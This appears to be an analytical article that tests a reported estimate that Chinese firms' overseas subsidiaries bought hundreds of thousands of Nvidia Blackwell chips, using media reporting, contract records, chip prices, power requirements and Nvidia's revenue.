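FDD's article begins by saying that the United States "may have allowed" the sales, and it acknowledges that the number is unclear. By the end, it says there is "clear evidence" that firms tied to China's military industry gained access to far more computing power than they could have bought at home. The closest it comes to such evidence is a *New York Times* report on the Chinese military's attempts to buy Nvidia chips, including attempts made before the US controls existed. That report concerns the military's own procurement and does not show that any subsidiary in Malaysia bought a Blackwell.

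### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia's comment to Reuters covered only its own shipments. A few days later, a spokesperson made a broader claim, telling Hawkins that the alleged loophole was "not a live issue for our ecosystem", which includes the server makers.

Nvidia decides how many chips each server maker gets, so it knows a great deal about where they go first, but it is less certain where they end up. In March 2026, three months before this statement, the authorities detained three people accused of deliberately mislabelling servers bound for Southeast Asia, in a case involving employees of the server maker Super Micro. In August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*, Nvidia drew up a kind of whitelist of companies it would sell to and sent staff to inspect customers' data centres at the urging of the White House. It would have had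 less need for these checks if it had already known who was using its chips. The Blackwell equipment later found in a Shanghai data centre included a GB300 NVL72 rack, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). These cases concern smuggling, but they show that Nvidia cannot be sure of everything that happens to its products after a server maker takes delivery.

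Nvidia also has strong reasons to deny large sales. Such sales would embarrass it in Washington, where Congress was considering a ban on Blackwell exports to China, and would expose the server makers it depends on to penalties.

Still, Nvidia's denial should not be dismissed, because the licence applications for Alibaba in Malaysia are consistent with it. The denial could also be true even if subsidiaries bought a large number of chips. If a Chinese company bought racks through a Singaporean firm that concealed its Chinese parent, the server maker could honestly say that it had never relied on the loophole. The denial and the purchases conflict directly only if server makers knowingly sold to Chinese-owned buyers without a licence, which McGuire's account of companies taking the rules literally implies.

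On 5 June Hawkins, who had sources inside the administration, reported that it was "unclear whether any such sales actually occurred". Reuters had said only that the number was unclear. Hawkins's article does not repeat the Reuters estimate. It reports that Trump officials were looking into whether companies had taken advantage of the confusion, so the government did not claim to know at that point.

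The officials' uncertainty is weak evidence that the purchases were few. When Schneider asked how many chips had gone out before the government noticed, McGuire replied that officials "wouldn't know", because a company that believes it needs no licence does not apply for one. Licence applications are the most obvious place for BIS to look, but only cautious exporters would have filed them. Hawkins's sources were well placed to describe the policy argument, but someone who follows racks from the factory to Johor might well know more about deliveries.

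### How the claim hardened

The number appears on many sites, which makes it look better supported than it is. Some of these pages are reprints of a Reuters story. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published the first version under the Reuters byline as *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, and The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* has the same text. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, published the revised version as *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026).

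Other outlets rewrote the story and introduced errors. The most consequential are in Tom's Hardware's article on the guidance. It attributed the estimate to a source who had spoken to the *South China Morning Post*, apparently because its writer had read the Reuters story there. Anyone who saw both articles could conclude that Reuters and the *Post* had each found a source. The article also said that the number of "servers" was probably in the hundreds of thousands. A standard Blackwell server holds eight chips, so even 200,000 servers would contain 1.6 million, more than half of all the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by late 2025. The headline does refer to chips, but it says they "have been acquired", whereas Reuters wrote that companies "may have" exported them.

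Several articles overstated the US government's role in the claim. Hoodline (2026) wrote that the Commerce Department had specifically cited Rubin, Blackwell and the MI350x, and TrendForce, drawing on another outlet, also attributed the examples to BIS. The guidance mentions no products. The examples come from the opening of Reuters' first version, and attributing them to BIS makes it look as if the agency had identified which chips got through. TrendForce also changed Reuters' one source to "sources".

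Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) overstates the period as an "18-month enforcement gap". The guidance came about twelve and a half months after the May 2025 announcement, so dividing the estimate by 18 would give a monthly rate about 30% too low.

Some articles reported the figure carefully. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* attributed it to a single source and kept the words "may have", and investingLive (2026) noted that it covered AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, credited Reuters and called the number uncertain, though the headline refers to a loophole that "let Chinese firms buy" the chips. Four days after its first article, The Next Web opened a summary of Hawkins's reporting by saying that the export ban had "leaked in practice", which Hawkins had not been able to establish.

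### The search for a second source

By early December 2026, the source of the Reuters estimate was still unnamed, and no second source had appeared. McGuire would have had many opportunities to offer a better number, as the Council on Foreign Relations lists more than a dozen media appearances by him between 16 and 24 November alone. But by then the news was about smuggling and Chinese shell companies, and none of the titles refers to purchases by subsidiaries.

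A different figure published that month could easily be mistaken for confirmation of this one. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that BIS had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) rounded the total up in its headline. The two figures are easy to confuse because both are in the hundreds of thousands and the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, the second half of the non-enforcement period. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) also reports that 150,000 of the chips were for Tencent "and its subsidiaries".

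But these were licensed sales to China, whereas the Reuters source was estimating exports to Chinese companies' units abroad, which supposedly needed no licence. BIS did not approve Blackwell chips for China in those months, so the licences must have covered other models. The entries are also marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't count deliveries.

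## Which Blackwell shipments are documented, and who bought them?

Journalists have traced several large Blackwell deals to Chinese users, but no named Chinese subsidiary clearly became the owner of the chips in any of them. ByteDance, Tencent and a start-up called INF Tech arranged to rent chips from companies in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia. Alibaba also rented chips, partly from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud firm that may have Chinese owners.

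Megaspeed's Malaysian unit ordered 249 of Nvidia's GB300 systems in July 2025, two months into the non-enforcement period. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is in China, this order is the closest documented case to a large purchase by a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary, but no one has established that the systems arrived.

### Aivres, the common supplier

Most of the Southeast Asian deals began with Aivres, a server maker in California. Asia Times reports that the *New York Times* found at least $5.6 billion in Aivres exports to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, including more than $3 billion in Blackwell computers. The figures come from trade records that the newspaper analysed with ImportGenius, which sells shipping data, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*. The *New York Times* reporters also read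 supply contracts, visited sites in three regions and concluded that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba.

These records are better evidence than the Reuters estimate because they cover goods that Aivres shipped. But they don't show how much Chinese subsidiaries bought, because a server can "serve" ByteDance whether ByteDance owns or rents it. The records also begin a year before the non-enforcement period and stop three months before it ended. They may therefore include Blackwell systems that Aivres shipped before May 2025, and they omit any that it shipped after February 2026.

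Aivres also has a Chinese shareholder, Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, which has been on the US Entity List since March 2023. A few months later, Inspur's Shenzhen-listed unit began calling its American business Aivres instead of Inspur Systems, and its next annual report omitted the business. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Inspur held 33% of Aivres, but PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* places the one-third stake in Aivres's parent company.

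Asia Times calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur. If that is right, a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary bought billions of dollars' worth of Blackwell chips. But Aivres bought them to resell, and a sale from Nvidia to a company in California is not an export. The headquarters test depends on who owned the companies Aivres sold to.

Inspur's blacklisting did not automatically apply to Aivres. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms, but Inspur's reported stake in Aivres was well below half. Nvidia told the *Times* that it sells only to well-known partners that work with it to comply with US rules. Later, in December 2026, a spokesperson said that Nvidia had no plans to sell to Aivres and was still finishing its checks on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit,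 Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

### INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance

INF Tech's deal is the smallest of the three large rentals that journalists have described in detail, and its chip purchase is the most certain. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 GB200 racks from Aivres for about $100 million, and INF Tech rented the computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which summarises a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, counts 2,304 chips, or 72 per rack.

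INF Tech was renting the racks from Indosat, so it could use them over a network while they stayed in Jakarta. In some retellings, the chips went to China instead. PC Gamer wrote that they had "made their way to China via an Indonesian company", and Asia Times, apparently referring to the same investigation, wrote of Aivres-built servers diverted into China. Both descriptions would make this a case of smuggling.

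Tencent's supplier was Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024. Datasection owned B200 chips in a data centre near Osaka and rented out the computing power, according to Benzinga (2025). It agreed in July 2025 to buy 5,000 B200s for $272 million, supported by a three-year contract worth $406 million, according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

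Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips* quotes a *Financial Times* report that, by December 2025, Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for much of its 15,000 Blackwell processors. People familiar with the arrangement said the customer was Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. Datasection's chief executive would not confirm the name.

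Some of the 15,000 chips may not have been running by then. The total came from deals that Datasection had announced for both Osaka and Sydney, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, and the Sydney cluster, which was to use B300s, was still being built up. Datasection is a listed company that announced its own purchases, so there is little doubt that it owns the chips, but the evidence for Tencent's role comes from unnamed people.

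The ByteDance deal is by far the largest of the three and the least certain. Aolani Cloud would buy about 500 racks from Aivres and run them in Malaysia. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion "if the plan goes through", according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal* report of March 2026. Aolani was operating about $100 million of hardware at the time, so it would have had to expand about 25-fold.

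None of these accounts reports that the 500 racks arrived. The *Journal* relied on people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify its report, according to TechNode Global. Aolani told Reuters that it follows the rules, but did not deny the plan. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had no objection to ByteDance using such a cluster, as long as Aolani followed US export controls in building it. ByteDance was also in talks about more capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder.

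The headline figure of 36,000 chips is thus a plan, and Aolani would own them if they came.

### Megaspeed's order of July 2025

Megaspeed is the hardest case to classify. The businesswoman Alice Huang founded it in 2023, Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade through public records, puts Megaspeed's imports between 2022 and 2025 at $4.6 billion. That total covers several generations of Nvidia hardware, not only Blackwell.

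In December 2026 Reuters published details from 110 internal contract approvals that Megaspeed recorded in 2024 and 2025. The entries add up to about $13.3 billion, which greatly overstates the hardware involved. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* that the total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals as well as completed sales.

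The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries Reuters' list of the largest deals. The most relevant is from July 2025, when Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 GB300 "computing modules" from Aivres for $804 million, plus $136 million of associated components.

"Module" is a loose term in the records, but here it almost certainly means an NVL72 rack. The price comes to $3.2 million per module, while the eight-chip H100 servers in the same records cost about $245,000 each. Another entry supports this reading. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, signed a supplementary agreement worth $1.1 billion for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, which Megaspeed had to deliver by 28 February 2026. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) Dividing 44,820 by 249 gives exactly 180, which is the capacity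 in petaflops of one NVL72 rack for dense 16-bit arithmetic, according to Nvidia's specification.

Such an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The two entries seem to describe the same 249 racks, which Speedmatrix bought and Alibaba then rented. The racks would hold 17,928 Blackwell chips. Adding the two entries together would count the same hardware twice, for a total of $1.9 billion.

The records appear to contain a second such pair. Speedmatrix agreed to buy 2,248 servers with older H200 chips for $547 million, and Apex had a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules. Megaspeed seems to have bought hardware to fill specific orders from Alibaba.

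Reuters could not establish which of the deals Megaspeed fulfilled. There is good reason to doubt that it fulfilled the Speedmatrix order, because Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month before Speedmatrix placed it. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports the no-sell listing, citing a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments.

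But Nvidia was not the direct seller, so the listing would have stopped the order only if Aivres respected it. The buyer presumably still expected to receive the racks when it approved a purchase of this size in July. It is also unclear how thoroughly Nvidia applied its decision. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's public directory still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner in November 2026. The directory may have been out of date, so it is weak evidence of delivery, and the purchase is documented only as an order.

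### Alibaba's deposits

Two larger entries from March 2025 name Apex as the customer. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules. The other, for $1.52 billion, concerns 440 systems with Blackwell chips. The Straits Times describes both as deposits, while AsiaOne, which carries the main Reuters story, calls the second an "order". AsiaOne also reports that both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power, under which the customer uses chips in overseas data centres instead of purchasing them, so the word "order" does not show that Alibaba's subsidiary bought Blackwell hardware.

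Both deposits work out at about $3.4 million to $3.5 million per unit, close to what Speedmatrix agreed to pay for a GB300 rack. If all 1,055 units were NVL72 racks, they would contain about 76,000 chips. But Megaspeed may never have had that many. The second entry may have revised the first instead of adding to it. Also, 615 racks would have cost around $2 billion, while the largest hardware order on Reuters' list is for $804 million. Megaspeed may have bought the racks from a supplier whose contracts are not in the records, or it may never have bought them.

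Alibaba appears to have advanced roughly what the hardware cost. The $1.1 billion agreement for the 249 racks would also have covered the $940 million that Speedmatrix was to spend on them and their components. Reuters had previously reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in Southeast Asia, so at least some of the deposits were paid.

A customer who pays for machines in advance and uses them for years bears much of an owner's usual risk. Megaspeed's companies were still the legal buyers, but someone at a server maker who knew that Alibaba was providing the money might well describe the racks as Alibaba's, and so count rented chips as Chinese purchases.

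The deposits date from two months before BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and they amended an even older agreement, so Alibaba did not turn to this arrangement because of confusion over the rules. Megaspeed's Thai unit had prepared for Blackwell equally early. It agreed to buy $22 million of non-Nvidia components for 85 racks of GB200 servers, which it planned to install in Bangkok in April 2025. The records do not identify the supplier of those servers or show that they were installed.

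### Who owns Megaspeed?

If the 249 racks arrived, whether they count as purchases by a Chinese company's subsidiary depends on who controls the buyer, Megaspeed. It began as a spin-off of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), and US officials have spent more than a year investigating its ownership. C4ADS found a web of ultimate beneficial owners, the people behind the registered shareholders, who "may have ties" to China. That finding is tentative, and a tie can be anything from a controlling stake to an old business relationship.

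On BIS's view of the rules then in force, the headquarters test required Speedmatrix to have a licence if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Its order would then be a large subsidiary purchase. If the ultimate parent is the company in Singapore, Alibaba would be renting the racks. The test concerns where companies are headquartered, so it might not apply to a Singaporean firm personally owned by a Chinese citizen.

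Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025, but neither statement establishes who owns the company.

The US blacklisting of 23 November 2026 doesn't settle the ownership question either. BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were diverting advanced chips or would do so. BIS can make that judgement without proving a past violation or identifying a Chinese parent. Sellers now need a licence to supply these companies with controlled technology whoever owns them, so ownership matters less for future sales. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that BIS had worded the listing broadly enough to cover chips made outside the United States, but BIS rejected his reading.

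Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied any diversion of restricted chips and promised to pursue all legal avenues (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). On the published evidence, the contracts are compatible with this denial, because the records that Reuters reviewed do not show any hardware reaching China. The records also do not name the end users of the computing power, so the match between Alibaba's 44,820 petaflops and the 249 racks shows only which customer Megaspeed had in mind.

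### The Blackwells in Shanghai

Blackwell chips reached a Chinese data centre with links to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. In November 2026, Shanghai Shuoyao offered hardware there as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The documents included a serial number that identified a GB300 NVL72 rack, according to The Business Times. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, whose parent is in Tokyo, had described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

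Loan filings are good evidence that the equipment exists, because a borrower who invents collateral risks prosecution for fraud. They are less useful for estimating how much there was. The $14 million loan is more than four times what Speedmatrix agreed to pay for one GB300 rack, so Shuoyao probably pledged other equipment too, or the lender valued a rack inside China far above its ordinary price. The filings identify 72 Blackwell chips in the rack and a few more in the server.

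The rack does not appear to be one of the 249 that Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres. Bloomberg traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The case is evidence of smuggling, but not of Megaspeed's involvement.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported from Nvidia. The missing chips could be in China, in storage, or at sites in other countries where Megaspeed had projects. The *New York Times* separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms tied to Huang, but that description does not identify them as Blackwell servers.

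### The cases by route

The table sorts these cases by the route the evidence best supports. It includes the licence applications for Alibaba, the only reported attempt to sell directly to a named Chinese company's overseas operations.

| Route | Chinese user | Owner | Seller | Quantity and value | Date, status and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary purchase | Alibaba in Malaysia | Alibaba, if a sale took place | Unnamed firms | Not published; "advanced Nvidia chips" | Licence applications, known from sources close to the US government; no reported delivery |
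| Rental, or subsidiary purchase if Megaspeed's parent is Chinese | Probably Alibaba's Apex | Speedmatrix, Malaysia | Aivres | 249 GB300 racks, 17,928 chips; $804 million | Ordered July 2025; internal records; delivery not established |
| Rental, or subsidiary purchase if Megaspeed's parent is Chinese | Not named | Megaspeed's Thai unit, presumably | Not named | 85 racks of GB200 servers; value not published | Planned for April 2025; internal records; delivery not established |
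| Rental | INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | Aivres | 32 GB200 racks, 2,304 chips; about $100 million | Bought by November 2025; newspaper investigation |
| Rental | Tencent | Datasection, Japan | Not named | 15,000 chips in Osaka and Sydney; contracts over $1.2 billion | Partly installed by December 2025; company announcements and unnamed sources |
| Rental | ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | Aivres | About 500 racks, 36,000 chips; over $2.5 billion | Planned in March 2026; unnamed sources; delivery not reported |
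| Smuggling | Shanghai Shuoyao | Shanghai Shuoyao | Traced to Gigabyte | One GB300 rack, 72 chips | In Shanghai by November 2026; loan filings |
| Smuggling | Shanghai Kezhan | Not established | Not named | One GB200 server | In Shanghai by late 2025; loan documents |
| Mixed or unknown | ByteDance, Alibaba and others | Various | Aivres | Over $3 billion of Blackwell systems | Shipped by February 2026; trade records and contracts |

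Adding up the rows would count some chips twice, because the last row overlaps with several others. Indosat's racks came from Aivres, went to Southeast Asia and arrived within the period of the trade records, so the $3 billion should already include them. It should also include the 249 racks if Aivres delivered them on time. Aolani also buys from Aivres, so the $3 billion may include some of its existing $100 million of hardware. But its expansion was still a plan in March 2026, after the records end, so most of the 500 racks would be additional. The $3 billion doesn't include Datasection's chips, which are in Japan and Australia.

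Megaspeed's totals overlap with Aivres's in the same way. The orders placed with Aivres on Reuters' list, for both Blackwell and older chips, total about $2.5 billion. If Aivres filled them, that equipment would be counted in both Aivres's $5.6 billion of exports to Southeast Asia and Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports.

### Did any Chinese subsidiary buy Blackwells?

None of these cases involves a named Chinese subsidiary that took ownership of Blackwell chips in the non-enforcement period. Apex comes closest, with a known address and billions of dollars committed to Blackwell systems, but it contracted for computing power rather than buying the chips. Such a purchase could still appear in ownership records that nobody has yet connected to a Chinese group.

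Hawkins reported that firms applied to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. These applications are the best evidence that somebody wanted to make a direct sale. If Alibaba had only wanted to rent, a cloud company would have owned the chips, and firms would have had no reason to apply. So there was probably demand for ownership as well as rentals.

The applications also suggest that some sellers still followed the headquarters test. Sellers did not need a licence for every customer in Malaysia, as they did for 45 other countries, so they most likely applied because Alibaba is headquartered in China. But the applications do not show that any chips were delivered, and BIS normally refused applications of this kind. Hawkins also did not say how many chips were involved or specify that they were Blackwell.

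The behaviour of the large Chinese companies gives some reason to doubt that purchases by overseas subsidiaries were common. The chips Tencent used belonged to a Japanese company that had recently left marketing services. Ten months into the non-enforcement period, ByteDance planned to depend on Aolani, a cloud firm that would have had to grow 25-fold to serve it. It is not obvious why ByteDance would have needed Aolani if its lawyers had been confident that its Singapore subsidiary could buy 500 racks from Aivres.

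However, companies also have ordinary reasons to rent, such as spreading the cost over several years and leaving the operation of the racks to someone else. Rentals are also easier for journalists to find. They were generally legal, so owners such as Datasection announced them to investors. A company that had bought chips through a disputed gap in the rules would have wanted to keep quiet about it, so the documented cases overrepresent rentals.

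Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Southeast Asia buy some servers outright. DIGITIMES reports that New H3C, a leading Chinese server vendor, exports directly to the regional subsidiaries of Chinese cloud companies. This shows that owning servers abroad is normal practice, but DIGITIMES does not describe these machines as Blackwell systems, and a Chinese vendor would have had trouble getting the chips legally.

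The best-known large buyers of AI chips in Southeast Asia are not Chinese. Ho (2026), in *Middlemen emerge as ASEAN's No. 2 AI compute buyers*, names the online retailer Shopee and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL Group among the biggest, and ranks middlemen as the second-largest group of buyers. A middleman can hold chips for a future tenant or resell them to a company that wants to keep its name off the original invoice. Such resales could conceal purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries, but they could also conceal smuggling.

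Aivres's shipments leave more room for unidentified purchases than any other documented source. Aivres sent more than $3 billion of Blackwell systems to Southeast Asia. Indosat's racks, Aolani's existing hardware and the Speedmatrix order account for at most about $1.1 billion of that, or only about $200 million if Speedmatrix never received its racks. The recipients of the other $2 billion or more may all have been independent cloud firms, or some may have belonged to Chinese groups. The *New York Times* found that ByteDance and Alibaba were among the companies that ultimately used Aivres's servers. Comparing the names on the shipping records with company registers would narrow this down, although a recipient may only be running the data centre for an owner whose name appears in neither.

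## Do prices, accounts and trade statistics fit the estimate?

The low end of "hundreds of thousands" is possible, but no published record confirms it. At the prices other buyers agreed to pay, 200,000 Blackwell chips would have cost $9 billion to $14 billion, and Nvidia sold more than enough chips to supply them. A total close to a million is almost certainly too high, because it would account for most of the computing power that the world's smaller owners hold. The trade records published so far cover fewer than 200,000 chips. Nvidia's accounts and Epoch AI's ownership data are of limited help because they would not identify a Chinese-owned company that bought its racks from a server maker.

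### What a chip cost

Converting between dollars and chips requires a price per chip, and the known prices differ widely. Tanna and Christy (2026), in *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, reported that the hardware for ByteDance's Malaysian plan could cost more than $2.5 billion. That is about $69,000 for each of the 36,000 chips, including its share of the rest of the system, such as the Grace processors, cabling and liquid cooling.

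Other buyers got lower prices. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip for the racks that INF Tech rented. Speedmatrix agreed to pay about $45,000, or $52,000 with associated components, and Datasection's first 5,000 B200s cost about $54,000 each. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for working out who owns the world's AI chips, GB200 racks typically cost less than $50,000 per chip, including networking.

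The ByteDance price may be higher because the plan dates from March 2026, eight months after the Speedmatrix order, and memory had become more expensive in the meantime. It is also unclear which chip the plan involved. The text of the Reuters summary refers to B200s, but the subheading on one website that reposted it refers to the newer B300. (The same subheading has ByteDance acquiring the chips, although the text describes a plan in which Aolani buys them.)

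The $2.5 billion may also cover more than the racks. Epoch AI found a similar problem in a *Financial Times* report that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for a data centre in Abilene, Texas. That is $100,000 per chip, about twice the normal price. Epoch AI concluded that the sum might include other equipment or a later expansion of the site.

Prices in most of these deals fall between $45,000 and $69,000 a chip. A lower assumed price makes 200,000 chips easier to afford, but it also increases the number of chips implied by a known sum, such as the value of a shipment.

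### What 200,000 chips would need

The table converts four possible totals into racks, money and electricity. The lowest is 100,000, in case the Reuters source was counting dies, and the highest is just above the top of the source's range.

| Blackwell chips | NVL72 racks | Cost at $45,000 per chip | Cost at $69,000 per chip | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,390 | $4.5 billion | $7 billion | 210–230 megawatts |
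| 200,000 | 2,780 | $9 billion | $14 billion | 420–450 megawatts |
| 500,000 | 6,940 | $22.5 billion | $35 billion | 1,040–1,130 megawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 13,890 | $45 billion | $69 billion | 2,080–2,260 megawatts |

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, excluding cooling. TechRadar's rating of 120 kilowatts per rack gives 1.7 kilowatts per chip, but that covers only the rack. Epoch AI adds 14% to server power for other IT equipment, which gives about 2.1 kilowatts per B200 and 2.3 per B300. The table uses these higher figures.

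Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Each B200 is rated at 1.2 kilowatts and each B300 at 1.4, so by that rule a site with 200,000 chips would need 480 to 560 megawatts.

A few companies of Alibaba's size could together afford 200,000 Blackwell chips, the low end of the estimate. The $4.2 billion that Alibaba's subsidiary Apex reportedly paid in advance for rented capacity would have bought 60,000 to 93,000 of them, so 200,000 would have cost two to three times as much, and 500,000 five to eight times as much.

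Chinese companies' reported capital spending cannot settle the question either. It includes buildings, ordinary servers and chips installed in China, so a large total would be consistent with Blackwell purchases abroad but wouldn't prove them. Epoch AI has the same difficulty with the large American technology companies, which publish their capital spending but not how much of it they spend on AI chips.

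Electricity is a stricter test, because someone has to provide data centers with enough power to run the chips. CoreWeave, an American company, is the largest neocloud by a wide margin. It added 490 megawatts of capacity in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it installed about 247,000 Nvidia chips that year. Chinese companies' subsidiaries would have needed nearly as much new capacity as CoreWeave added in 2025 to run 200,000 Blackwells. To run 500,000, they would have needed more than the 850 megawatts CoreWeave had in total at the end of 2025.

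The subsidiaries could have spread the chips across many sites. A total of 200,000 chips would make between five and six clusters the size of the one planned for ByteDance, and 500,000 would make about 14. Malaysia's total data-centre capacity is only a loose limit on the number of chips, because other tenants use much of it and some of the buildings can't cool an NVL72 rack. The disputed gap also applied to most of the world, so Chinese companies could have put chips in other countries, such as Indonesia or Japan.

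Aolani's published plans included about 80 megawatts committed in Malaysia for 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, the 36,000 Blackwell chips in the ByteDance plan would use 75 to 81 megawatts. This suggests that Aolani had arranged space for about that many chips, although the 80 megawatts may include cooling. Aolani hoped to add another 500 megawatts, enough for more than 200,000 chips, but they would not be available until more than a year after the non-enforcement period ended.

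Subsidiaries may also have stored chips, since any that thought the gap might close had a reason to buy before their data centres were ready. But storing chips is expensive because they lose value quickly. Epoch AI assumes for this reason that CoreWeave buys chips only weeks before it can plug them in. CoreWeave's managers said they had installed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the buildings. Some stockpiling is plausible, but it probably doesn't account for hundreds of thousands of chips.

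The power test therefore makes 500,000 chips hard to believe and a million much harder. Reaching 200,000 would have required several companies to expand unusually fast at the same time. A total of 100,000 would not have been remarkable, since Oracle's Abilene site alone had about that many Blackwells by September 2025.

### What the trade records cover

The best published evidence of physical shipments is Aivres's export records, which list more than $3 billion of Blackwell systems. $3 billion would buy about 43,000 chips at $69,000 each, or about 67,000 at $45,000. Even if Chinese subsidiaries bought all of them, other server makers would have had to supply at least 133,000 more to reach a total of 200,000.

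The part of Aivres's shipments with no known recipient is smaller still, at about $2 billion of systems, which would contain 29,000 to 44,000 chips. If the ByteDance plan had not begun and Speedmatrix received its racks, subsidiaries could have bought at most that many chips from Aivres, unless any of the known deals were misclassified.

Adding Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports doesn't close the gap. Even if all of that hardware was Blackwell and none of it overlapped with Aivres's shipments, which is unrealistic, the two together would be worth $7.6 billion, enough for 169,000 chips at the lower price or 109,000 at the higher one.

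If the Reuters source was right, most of the chips reached their buyers through shipments missing from the published records. That is possible. Reporters examined Aivres and Megaspeed because they already had reasons to suspect them, and the records do not cover sales by larger server makers such as Dell and Super Micro. The gap between the records and the estimate is a reason to doubt the estimate, but it would be a stronger one if someone had searched every server maker's exports and found nothing more.

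National import statistics include all the suppliers, but they don't identify the buyer's parent company, which is the most important information here. Suppose the fictional Lanting Malaysia imports ten racks. The customs declaration gives the type of goods, their value, the country they came from and the company receiving them, which may be a freight agent or the data centre's operator. The declaration need not name Lanting's parent in Hangzhou.

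The monthly totals that governments publish also omit company names. They combine Lanting's racks with those of American cloud companies and with ordinary office servers in a single figure for computers or processors. Such a figure can set an upper limit on what subsidiaries installed in Malaysia, but it can't show how much of the total went to Chinese owners.

The value of imports can also rise faster than the number of chips. In Megaspeed's records, one GB300 rack, which contains 72 chips, cost about as much as 13 of the older H100 servers, which contain 104 chips in total. A country that switched from H100 servers to GB300 racks could import the same value of equipment every month and receive fewer but more powerful chips.

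Adding countries' import figures together can also count the same goods twice. If a rack stops in Singapore on its way to Johor, both Singapore and Malaysia may record it as an import. If someone later smuggles the rack into China, Malaysia's import figure would still include it.

### Could Nvidia have supplied the chips?

Nvidia's data-centre business brought in about $230 billion in the four quarters from 28 April 2025 to 26 April 2026, according to its filings. Those quarters cover all but the last five weeks of the non-enforcement period.

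About half of this revenue came from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for February to April 2026, attributes the rest to AI clouds, industrial companies, other enterprises and government-backed projects. Chinese companies' subsidiaries would belong in this second group, which accounted for about $115 billion over the four quarters.

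Nvidia receives less than the full price of a rack because the server maker adds its own parts and profit. If Nvidia receives about $40,000 per Blackwell chip, which is probably a generous assumption, 200,000 chips would bring it $8 billion, or 7% of its sales to customers other than hyperscalers. The share would be 17% for 500,000 chips and 35% for a million.

Nvidia could easily have supplied 200,000 chips. It could physically have supplied a million too, but Chinese subsidiaries would then have bought more than a third of everything it sold outside the hyperscalers, in competition with CoreWeave, xAI and dozens of other neoclouds. It's hard to see how Nvidia or the other buyers competing for scarce chips could have overlooked a group of customers that large.

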